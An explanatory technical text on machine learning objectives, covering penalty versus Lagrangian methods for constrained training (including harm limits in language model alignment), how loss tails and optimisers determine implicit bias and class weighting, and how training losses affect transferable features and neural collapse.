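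Convexity prevents this. At the solution of a constrained problem, the objective plus the multiplier times the restricted quantity has zero slope. If both functions are convex and any equality constraints are linear, every flat point of this sum is a global minimum, so using the multiplier as the penalty coefficient makes the constrained solution a minimum of the penalised objective. In the example, both functions curve downwards, so the flat point is a maximum.

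Penalties can work on neural networks even though the networks are rarely convex in their parameters. A weighted sum misses a solution only where the curve of possible trade-offs is not convex at the required limit. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for this would require solving the constrained problem first.

The failure also depends on penalising the whole quantity rather than only the violation. If the penalty is instead c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), the penalised objective is lowest at the constraint boundary, x ≈ 0.524, for any c above 1.73. Gradient descent can still get stuck at π/2 if it starts nearby. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

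### The Lagrangian method

The method that Ramirez and colleagues use as their main alternative adjusts the price during training. For an objective f(x) and a constraint g(x) ≤ ε, it works with the function

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ · (g(x) − ε)

and looks for the x that minimises it while λ ≥ 0 maximises it. If x breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ increases L without end, so no such x can be a solution. If g(x) is below the limit, the best λ is zero and only f matters. Training usually starts with λ = 0 and alternates between two updates:

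1. λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ · (g(x) − ε))
2. x ← x − η₁ · (∇f(x) + λ · ∇g(x))

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. The first update raises the multiplier λ while the model violates the constraint and lowers it when the model is strictly within the limit. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the objective penalised with the current λ. For an equality constraint, λ can be negative, so the first update omits the maximum. If η₂ = 0, λ never changes and the method becomes a fixed penalty.

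The one-weight example illustrates the updates. The loss is ½(3 − w)², the limit is w ≤ 2, and both step sizes are 0.5. The weight starts at 3, which minimises the loss when there is no limit.

| Step | λ | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.99 |

The values settle at λ = 1 and w = 2, as in the earlier table. They overshoot first because λ builds up while the weight is above the limit and then takes time to come down.

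In harder problems, the overshooting may never stop. On the cosine example, the plain updates circle the solution or get stuck at an end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes λ respond to changes in the violation as well as to its size. With damping, the method found the right x at every limit they tested. *AL-CoLe* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a classifier with fairness constraints. The plain method oscillated, while a version with an extra quadratic term for violations was smoother, slightly more accurate on held-out data and closer to meeting the constraints.

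Medical imaging provides stronger evidence of difficulty. In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to outline objects in images from constraints on the objects' size and position instead of full outlines. They measured overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. On artificial images with two constraints, the standard Lagrangian method scored 0.005, while their method, in which the loss rises steeply as a prediction approaches a limit, scored 0.945. On prostate scans with many competing constraints, the Lagrangian method and a quadratic penalty on violations both scored 0.000, while their method scored 0.813. With a single size constraint and a few labelled points, the Lagrangian method scored 0.752 and theirs 0.823.

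Ramirez and colleagues argue that such problems are a reason to improve constrained methods, since a penalised objective is just as non-convex. That is reasonable, and Kervadec and colleagues did not test damped updates, but their results show that a designer cannot assume the simplest Lagrangian method will work when many constraints compete.

### What finding a coefficient costs

To measure how much effort tuning takes, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. They tried a very low and a very high penalty coefficient, then repeatedly halved the interval between them on a logarithmic scale. They stopped when the share of active weights was within one percentage point of 50%.

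| Run | Penalty coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven full training runs. They report, citing earlier work by some of the same researchers, that a constrained method needs only one. In their timings, a constrained run took 8.30 minutes and a penalised run took 8.17, so seven penalised runs would take almost an hour.

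The experiment supports the argument about tuning but not the argument that penalties can miss the solution, since the seventh coefficient worked. It also gives little support to the claim that too much sparsity hurts performance. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, including the run with only a quarter of the weights active, and the paper reports no accuracy on new images.

In the second experiment, a linear classifier had to separate 400 points, half of them in class 0 and half in class 1. The constraint was that the average predicted probability of class 0 must be at least 70%, which forces the classifier to make some mistakes. Ramirez and colleagues used the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for λ. Some of the results were:

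| Value | Penalty: average probability | Penalty: accuracy | Lagrangian: average probability | Lagrangian: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Training came within a point of the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, but with none of the 20 penalty coefficients. The five smallest step sizes failed because λ grew too slowly, or not at all when the step size was zero. Many step sizes work because the step size affects how quickly training reaches the solution, while changing the penalty coefficient changes the solution itself.

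Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works. This seems likely, because λ settled at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs. The result is good evidence that the Lagrangian method is easier to tune on this problem, but it is weak evidence about large networks, because the problem has only two inputs and one constraint.

### Fairness and safety requirements

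A fairness requirement might limit the gap between two groups' average predictions. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the limit into the network itself, through a layer whose outputs always satisfy it. The paper compares this layer with projection, which moves outputs to the nearest ones that meet the limit, and with a penalty. The networks classified face photographs from two collections, CelebA and FairFace. These are the accuracies for three of the five architectures, under a relatively loose limit:

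| Architecture | Method | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Fairness layer | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| | Projection | 86.1% | 74.8% |
| | Penalty | 52.2% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Fairness layer | 90.4% | 76.5% |
| | Projection | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| | Penalty | 70.5% | 55.1% |
| DenseNet | Fairness layer | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| | Projection | 87.4% | 73.9% |
| | Penalty | 50.1% | 55.1% |

With the penalty, all five architectures had exactly the same accuracy on FairFace, probably because they gave every photograph the same label, which leaves no gap between groups but is useless. A lower penalty coefficient would presumably have raised accuracy and widened the gap, so the size of the layer's advantage depends on how well the researchers tuned the penalty.

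For language models, a common safety formulation maximises the average helpfulness of responses while keeping their average harmfulness below a limit. Convexity partly returns because a language model produces a probability distribution over responses. In the cosine example, if only the *average* of sin x has to stay at or below 0.5, tossing a coin between x = 0 and x = π/2 satisfies the limit and lowers the average of cos x from 0.866 to 0.5. Mixing lets a weighted sum reach trade-offs it would otherwise miss. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this structure to replace the search over all possible response distributions with a search for a single number, λ. But a real network cannot produce every distribution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is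 no longer concave in the network's parameters, so practical methods alternate between updating the model and updating λ.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for a fixed coefficient, which Ramirez and colleagues oppose. Pandit and colleagues object that the Lagrangian method guarantees safety only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. Their objective subtracts λ · max(0, average harm − limit) from average helpfulness, so the penalty applies only when average harm exceeds the limit.

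They prove that the best model under this objective is at least as helpful as the best model that meets the limit, and that a large λ keeps its violation small. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R, its harm exceeds the limit by at most R/λ, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in helpfulness. With scores from 0 to 1, a λ of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. In practice they use a moderate λ, and training may not find the best model, so the guarantee does not fully apply to the models they trained.

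Human evaluators preferred the responses of Pandit and colleagues' model to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because they also replaced the model that scores harm. They had found that words such as "dangerous" affected the earlier model's scores even in refusals. A limit on average harm still allows some harmful responses, whichever method enforces it.

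Meeting a limit on the training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data. The best model under a constraint is often exactly at the limit, so chance alone can push it over. If a model gives unsafe answers to exactly 2% of all possible prompts, its rate will be above 2% in over 40% of random samples of 1,000 prompts. The rate on new prompts may be higher still if the model has adapted to its training prompts. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge the problem but respond that requirements enforced through penalties need not generalise any better. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) extends existing guarantees for limits to requirements that a quantity equal a set value, such as a fixed rate of positive predictions for each group. Both sets of guarantees need a sufficiently flexible model class, and those for equalities rest on stronger assumptions. A designer can leave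 a safety margin by training with a stricter limit than the finished model has to meet, but this usually reduces performance.

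## How the loss function chooses among models that fit the data equally well

An *overparameterised model* has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly in many different ways. These solutions all have the same training loss, but they can make very different predictions on new data. Training still ends at one of them. *Implicit bias* is a preference among equally good solutions that arises from the training process and is not written into the objective. The loss function can affect this preference because its slope at each point determines how training changes the parameters.

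### Many solutions to one equation

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5. The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², which is zero for every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). For a new input of (3, −2), these three pairs give predictions of 15, 7 and −1.

Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (1, 2). The slope of the loss in w₂ is always twice the slope in w₁, so every step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. With a step size of 0.05, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and continue in a straight line toward the line of solutions. The two lines cross at a right angle, so (1, 2) is the solution closest to the starting point. Its sum of squared weights is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

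The objective does not penalize large weights. The weights are small because they start at zero and move only in the direction of the training input. Stopping early worked nearly as well as weight decay in the experiment with 200 weights because a short run leaves the weights close to zero. If gradient descent starts from (4, 0) instead, it ends at (4.2, 0.4), the closest solution to that point. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model similarly tends to find solutions near its starting point (see "Imitation and reward objectives in fine-tuning").

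The argument extends to any number of examples. In a linear model, each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one weight vector of that form fits all the data. It has the smallest sum of squares of all the weight vectors that fit, so Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues call it the minimum-norm interpolation in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2021).

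So far the shape of the loss makes no difference. Huber loss also has slopes in the ratio 1 to 2 in this example, so gradient descent would again end at (1, 2). The shape matters when the loss has no minimum.

### Classification losses without a minimum

For a classifier, let s be the label (+1 or −1) times the model's output. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), falls towards zero as s grows but never reaches it. If a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, doubling its weights doubles every s and lowers the loss. No finite weights minimize the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

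The decision boundary depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so doubling the weights doesn't change any predicted label. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier trained on data that a flat boundary can separate, this direction converges to that of the *maximum-margin* separator. This is the separator with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. As Byrd and Lipton summarise it, this happens because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss as the weights grow.

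Two examples at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary illustrate this. Their values of s are these distances times the length of the weight vector. The table shows what share of the total slope of the loss comes from the nearer example, for exponential loss, e^(−s), and for a loss of 1/s:

| Length of the weight vector | Exponential loss | Loss of 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 80% |
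| 10 | 99.995% | 80% |

Under exponential loss, almost all of each training step soon goes into moving the boundary away from the nearest example. This continues until other examples are equally near and no move would increase the boundary's distance from the nearest examples. Logistic loss behaves the same way because it nearly equals e^(−s) when s is large. Under a loss of 1/s, distant examples keep their influence no matter how large the weights become.

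Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin very slowly. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives the rate as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the remaining gap means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Real training runs may therefore stop well short of the limit, though they often continue after training errors reach zero. Byrd and Lipton note that accuracy on new data can keep improving during this period even while log loss on the same data gets worse. The loss gets worse because larger weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones.

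### Exponential and polynomial tails

The *tail* of a loss is its behaviour for large s. An exponential tail shrinks like e^(−s), while a polynomial tail shrinks like a power of 1/s, such as 1/s or 1/s². *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) shows how this difference affects linear classifiers.

Ji and colleagues compare gradient descent with the *regularisation path*, which contains, for each length B, the weight vector with the lowest training loss among those no longer than B. They assume that the loss is convex and falls strictly towards zero, that the average training loss has no minimum, and that the steps are small enough. Under these conditions, if either gradient descent or the path settles on a direction as training continues or B increases, the other settles on the same one. To find that direction, it is therefore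 enough to study the path, which depends only on the data and the loss.

When the loss has an exponential tail, the path always converges to the maximum-margin direction. It also converges when the tail is polynomial, but the limiting direction can have a much smaller margin. Some losses produce no limiting direction at all. Ji and colleagues construct one that alternates between e^(−s) and 1/s infinitely often, with the switches so far apart that the best direction keeps changing.

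Their example of a shrinking margin has n training examples in two dimensions, all with the label +1. One is at (0.6, −0.8) and the other n − 1 are copies of (0.1, 0.1). The boundary must pass through the origin. Since a copy occupies no new position, the maximum margin is 0.136 however many copies there are. With a tail of 1/s, by contrast, the limiting direction is the one that minimises the sum of 1/distance over all examples, and every copy adds a term to that sum. More copies make it worthwhile to move the boundary away from them and towards the single example:

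| Number of examples | Exponential tail: margin | Tail of 1/s: distance to the copies | Tail of 1/s: distance to the single example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.010 |

With ten examples, the two losses give nearly the same margin. With 10,000, the boundary under the polynomial tail almost touches the single example while gaining only a few thousandths in distance from the copies. For a tail of 1/s^b, Ji and colleagues prove that the margin in this example shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)). The margin therefore shrinks faster when the tail falls more slowly (smaller b).

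Whether this is a defect depends on the data. If the copies are 9,999 independent observations and the single example is a recording error, ignoring how many copies there are discards useful information. Ji and colleagues say that the difference in margins does not fully explain why practitioners avoid losses with polynomial tails.

### When different losses give nearly the same solution

Two-dimensional examples exaggerate the importance of the loss. When there are many more features than examples, quite different losses can produce the same classifier. Suppose two inputs are at right angles, (1, 0) with the label +1 and (0, 1) with the label −1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, −1). With squared error and the labels as target values, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (1, −1), and a loss of 1/s leads to the same direction by symmetry. Random inputs with thousands of independent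 features are almost at right angles, so a similar argument nearly applies.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, with enough independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the maximum-margin separator is very likely to be the minimum-norm solution that fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly. The two coincide when every training example lies exactly at the margin. For n examples with d features, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n if d is greater than 10n ln n + n − 1. For 100 examples, about 4,700 features are enough for a probability of at least 98%. Squared error, logistic loss and hinge loss then lead to the same classifier if each is trained with a suitable method. Plain gradient descent may not be suitable for hinge loss, because the loss reaches zero at finite weights and training can stop before the margin is as large as possible.

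Losses with polynomial tails also produce a direction close to the minimum-norm direction. Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, bound the difference between the two. With independent features of equal variance, the bound is proportional to √(n/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of features, so multiplying the number of features by 100 divides the bound by 10. They also show that exact agreement is rarer for these losses than for losses with exponential tails.

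The results depend on the variance being spread over many directions. If a few features account for most of it, the inputs are far from perpendicular and the losses can again lead to different models. Both proofs also concern linear models, but experiments with neural networks suggest a similar pattern. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a comparison by Hui and Belkin across several applications and architectures, in which squared error and cross-entropy performed similarly, with squared error doing better on most classification tasks. The choice of training loss may therefore matter less for ordinary accuracy than its theoretical properties suggest. It matters more when a designer wants some errors to count more than others.

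### Why class weights lose their effect

The exponential tail explains why class weights of up to 256 to 1 had almost no effect on Byrd and Lipton's finished networks. Multiplying the loss of an example by 256 gives

256 · e^(−s) = e^(−(s − 5.5))

because 5.5 is the natural logarithm of 256. The weight has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from s. Early in training, when s is around 1, this is a large change. Once s has reached several hundred, it hardly matters. Another way to see it is that a weight of 256 is equivalent to 256 copies of the same example, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

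Byrd and Lipton's other tests mostly fit this explanation. The penalty on large parameters, which stops s from growing, preserved some of the class weights' effect. Dropout preserved none, and it does not stop s from growing. Discarding examples of one class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the networks' predictions, as one would expect if the examples' positions matter rather than their weights. Flipping 5% of the labels made little difference because the networks fitted the wrong labels too. It is harder to explain why class weights kept some of their effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, even though the network's outputs still became large.

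The effect of the importance weights takes time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as matching took over 100 passes to settle. After the usual amount of training, the weights would still have an effect, and its size would depend on when training stopped.

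Wang and colleagues restored the weights' effect by changing the tail of the loss. Their loss resembles logistic loss for small s and falls like 1/s^α for large s. When α = 1, multiplying 1/s by 256 has the same effect as dividing s by 256, which is a large change however big s becomes. For linear classifiers, they prove that gradient descent tends to the direction that minimises the weighted sum of 1/distance^α, so the weights affect the boundary permanently.

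They tested this on two image tasks, with α = 1 and ten runs per setting. In one, the networks learned to tell cats from dogs from a collection with ten times as many cats, and the test set had equal numbers of each. In the other, they learned to tell blonde from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The training set contained four groups, defined by hair colour and sex, with between 33 and 1,446 photographs each, while the test set had 180 from each group. The standard weights make up for the difference in numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried stronger weights, raising the standard ones to the power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces. All networks trained until they fitted the training set. These are their accuracies on the test sets:

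| Weights | Cats and dogs: cross-entropy | Cats and dogs: polynomial tail | Hair colour: cross-entropy | Hair colour: polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Standard | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Stronger | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |

Accuracy rose with the strength of the weights on both tasks when the loss had a polynomial tail, but on neither task with cross-entropy. This is good evidence that the tail of the loss determines whether weighting is effective in networks that fit their training data, even though the proofs cover only linear models.

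The practical gain is smaller than the comparison within each row suggests. On cats and dogs, the polynomial loss with standard weights only matched unweighted cross-entropy. Early stopping was also a strong alternative. When Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation data, cross-entropy with standard weights reached 62.5% on cats and dogs and 84.9% on faces, the latter higher than any figure in the table. In a further comparison with more extensive tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3% on cats and dogs, and a loss that applies additive and multiplicative constants for each class to the network's outputs reached 69.3%.

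Lai and Muthukumar later derived a formula for how strongly weights act under a polynomial tail. If the inputs are all at right angles and equally long, giving an example a weight of Q multiplies its distance from the boundary, relative to unweighted examples, by

Q^(1/(α + 2))

With α = 1, a weight of 10 therefore increases the relative distance by a factor of only 2.15, and increasing it by a factor of 10 requires a weight of 1,000. This helps explain why the stronger weights did better, and it agrees with a theoretical result from Wang and colleagues. For data from two clusters, where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, they found that the rare class needs a weight of about τ³ instead of the usual τ. With that weight, the error rate on balanced test data can approach zero, while the maximum-margin classifier's error rate stays above 12.5% if the imbalance is severe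 enough.

### How the optimiser changes the answer

Everything so far has assumed gradient descent. The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is enough to test Enni and Assent's claim that the learning algorithm implies no behaviour of its own. *Sign descent* moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its slope. *Coordinate descent* moves only the weight with the steepest slope. With suitably small steps from zero, all three methods bring the squared error down to zero:

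| Method | Weights | Quantity that is as small as possible | Prediction for (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squared weights | −1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | largest weight | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | −5 |

The model, the data, the loss and the starting point are the same in each row, yet the predictions differ, even in sign. Each method takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for its size, but the methods measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the ordinary length of the step, sign descent uses the largest change in any weight, and coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes.

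Fan and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy on several separable classes. Each method of this kind maximises the margin defined by its own measure of size. For example, among classifiers with no weight above 1 in magnitude, sign descent finds the one that gives the correct class the largest worst-case lead over any other.

The same is true of Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent slopes, so all parameters move at similar speeds, much as in sign descent. Fan and colleagues' proof leaves out the *stability constant*, typically 10⁻⁸, that programmers add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In their experiments with the constant, Adam at first approached the same margin as sign descent, but drifted towards the margin of gradient descent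 once the slopes had become small relative to the constant. They consider the drift irrelevant in practice because it takes unrealistically long to appear.

Muon, a newer optimiser that developers use to train large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and Muon's ideal update is the gradient with all of these factors set to 1. Fan and colleagues' results imply that this idealised version maximises the margin under the *spectral norm*, which measures a matrix's size by its largest stretching factor.

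Muon as used in practice behaves differently in the long run from Muon with exact updates. Exact updates take a lot of computation, so Muon approximates them with five rounds of a polynomial formula, and it includes a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with any fixed number of rounds and any fixed positive constant, Muon ends at the same margin as gradient descent on separable linear problems, given small enough steps. Before applying the formula, Muon divides the gradient by its length plus the constant. When the gradient is long, the constant has almost no effect. When the gradient is much shorter than the constant, the result is roughly the gradient divided by 10⁻⁷. The polynomial is almost linear for such small values, so Muon is then approximately gradient descent with a large step size.

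In the smallest example, the only training input is a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent learns diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and ideal Muon learns equal ones. Practical Muon approaches the ratio 2 to 1 whether the constant is large or small, but takes longer when it is smaller. If the constant is zero and the number of rounds stays at five, the ratio is between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither margin and gives the larger entry the smaller weight. Wu and colleagues could recover the spectral margin by slowly increasing the number of rounds during training. For one version of the formula, their schedule requires 69 rounds at the millionth step.

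These results hold in the limit of very long training. For inputs of length 1, the gradient of logistic loss falls below 10⁻⁷ only when s is around 16 or more on nearly every training example. A language model whose training loss stays well above zero never reaches that point, so the proof does not describe its training. The proof does show that a detail meant only to prevent a numerical error can determine which solution an optimiser eventually converges to.

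*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the results for Adam and ideal Muon beyond linear models. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its parameters by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. For smooth homogeneous networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam without the constant favours a large margin relative to the largest parameter, while Muon favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. Their experiments confirmed that the optimiser determines which margin training increases. The guarantee is weaker than for linear models. It assumes that the direction of the parameters settles and that the step size shrinks during training. The endpoint also satisfies the conditions for a maximum margin only locally, so a solution with a larger margin may exist elsewhere.

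### When the objective settles the answer

Enni and Assent's claim does hold when the objective has a single minimum and training reaches it. Adding weight decay with λ = 0.1 to the squared error in the equation example gives the objective

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + 0.05 · (w₁² + w₂²)

The objective now includes a preference for small weights, and its only minimum is at about (0.99, 1.98). Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent would all end there if their steps became small enough, and they would differ only in how long they took. The preference for small weights therefore no longer depends on which algorithm is used.

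Ji and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier without a penalty, the weight vector approaches the same direction as if the loss were minimized under a limit on the vector's length and that limit were steadily loosened. Researchers can therefore describe the algorithm's preference as part of an objective and study it without following the training steps. For sign descent, the description would need a limit on the size of the largest weight instead.

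In large networks, the objective alone does not determine which model training finds. A penalised objective can have many local minima, and the algorithm and starting point affect which one training reaches. The effect of a penalty can also depend on the optimiser. Under gradient descent, weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead shrinks the weights in a separate operation, without including the penalty in the gradient. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof by Xie and Li that the points where AdamW can settle satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the loss under a limit on the size of the largest parameter.

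Class weights lose their effect only gradually, so their influence on the final model also depends on how long training runs. A designer who needs a particular preference, such as a larger penalty for missing a rare class, is safer choosing an objective that still produces that preference after the network fits every training example, or checking the effect on held-out data at the point where training will stop.

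## How the objective shapes a network's internal features

Two networks can make the same predictions but compute them differently. This matters when somebody reuses a trained network for a new task, because the task may need information that one network kept and the other discarded.

### Measuring what a network computes

A network's *internal representation* of an input is the list of numbers, or *features*, that one of its layers produces for that input. Researchers often study the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Suppose two networks both tell cats from dogs perfectly, and their penultimate layers produce these features for four photographs:

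| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Cat outdoors | 1 | (1, −1) |
| Dog indoors | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| Dog outdoors | −1 | (−1, −1) |

A *linear probe* tests what a representation can be used for. The researcher freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. A probe for "indoors" works perfectly on network B, whose second feature records exactly that, but can do no better than guessing on network A.

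*Representational similarity* measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. The first feature of one network need not correspond to the first feature of another, so a common approach is to calculate how similar each pair of images is within each network, then compare the two tables of similarities. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between these tables, after centring. Rotating a network's features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the CKA. Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.71. A network that recorded only whether a photograph was taken indoors would have a CKA of 0 with network A.

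### Better on ImageNet, worse elsewhere

In 2020, a Google team compared nine objectives on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with each objective. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, which is log loss on probabilities that the softmax function computes from the network's raw scores. The alternatives included:

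- label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others;
- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question;
- a logit penalty, which adds the squares of the raw scores to the loss;
- cosine softmax, which bases the scores on the angles between the features and each class's weights, ignoring their lengths.

They then reused the networks on eight other image collections, either by training a linear probe on frozen features or by *fine-tuning*, which continues training all the parameters on the new task. The table shows six of the nine objectives. In the "Cars" collection, the task is to identify a car's model.

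| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned | Eight tasks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
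| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% | 85.6% |

Every alternative except squared error beat softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet by a small but statistically significant margin. With frozen features, however, softmax cross-entropy did best on most of the other tasks. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences, though cosine softmax still averaged about a point lower than softmax cross-entropy, mainly because of its results on one scene dataset.

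Measured with CKA, corresponding layers were similar under all nine objectives through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third. This helps explain the effect of fine-tuning, which changes the late layers substantially and so largely overwrites the layers that the objective had affected.

The poor results with frozen features seem to come from *class separation*, which Kornblith and colleagues define as

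R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity between two images' features. Network A has a class separation of 1, because both cats have the same features and so do both dogs. Network B has a class separation of 0.5. In the experiment, two training photographs from the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two photographs in general under softmax cross-entropy, but only about 16% as far apart under squared error. ImageNet has a single class for sports cars, so a network loses nothing on ImageNet by giving all sports cars nearly the same features. A probe that has to tell one model from another then has little to work with.

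A second experiment varied class separation without switching to another loss. Cosine softmax has a setting called the temperature, which scales the scores. Raising it increased class separation and made the frozen features less useful for cars:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
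| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

Between the last two rows, accuracy on cars fell by 19 points while accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, so higher ImageNet accuracy does not explain why features transfer badly. Kornblith and colleagues also found that data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, raised ImageNet accuracy with little change in class separation, so higher accuracy does not require more separation.

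Highly separated features can help when a new task shares classes with the training data, because the features have specialised in those classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new classifiers for ImageNet's own classes on 40,000 held-out images, the features from softmax cross-entropy did worst. Several alternatives also did slightly better than softmax cross-entropy on a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. The researchers caution that larger datasets with more classes might weaken the trade-off. The network they used, ResNet-50, is also small by current standards.

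### Neural collapse

Network A is a small example of *neural collapse*, a pattern Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. They observed it in classifiers that were trained long after they had fitted their data. All training examples of a class end up with the same penultimate features. The class averages are equally spaced and as far apart as possible, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The output weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

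Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, proved that several losses share this arrangement as their ideal solution. Their theorem covers cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, and earlier work had reached a similar result for squared error. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The network is so flexible that its penultimate features can take any values, whatever the images look like.
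- Each class has the same number of training examples.
- There are more features than classes.
- The objective includes a penalty on the size of the features and output weights.

These losses treat all wrong classes alike. For a given total lead of the correct class's score over the others, the loss is lowest when the wrong classes all have equal scores. The penalty favours the smallest features and weights that produce such scores, and the symmetrical arrangement keeps them smallest for all classes together. The optimisation problem is the same for every example of a class and has a single best solution, so those examples get the same features. The choice of loss can still change the scale of the features. This result resembles the maximum-margin one for linear classifiers, except that training moves the features as well as the boundary.

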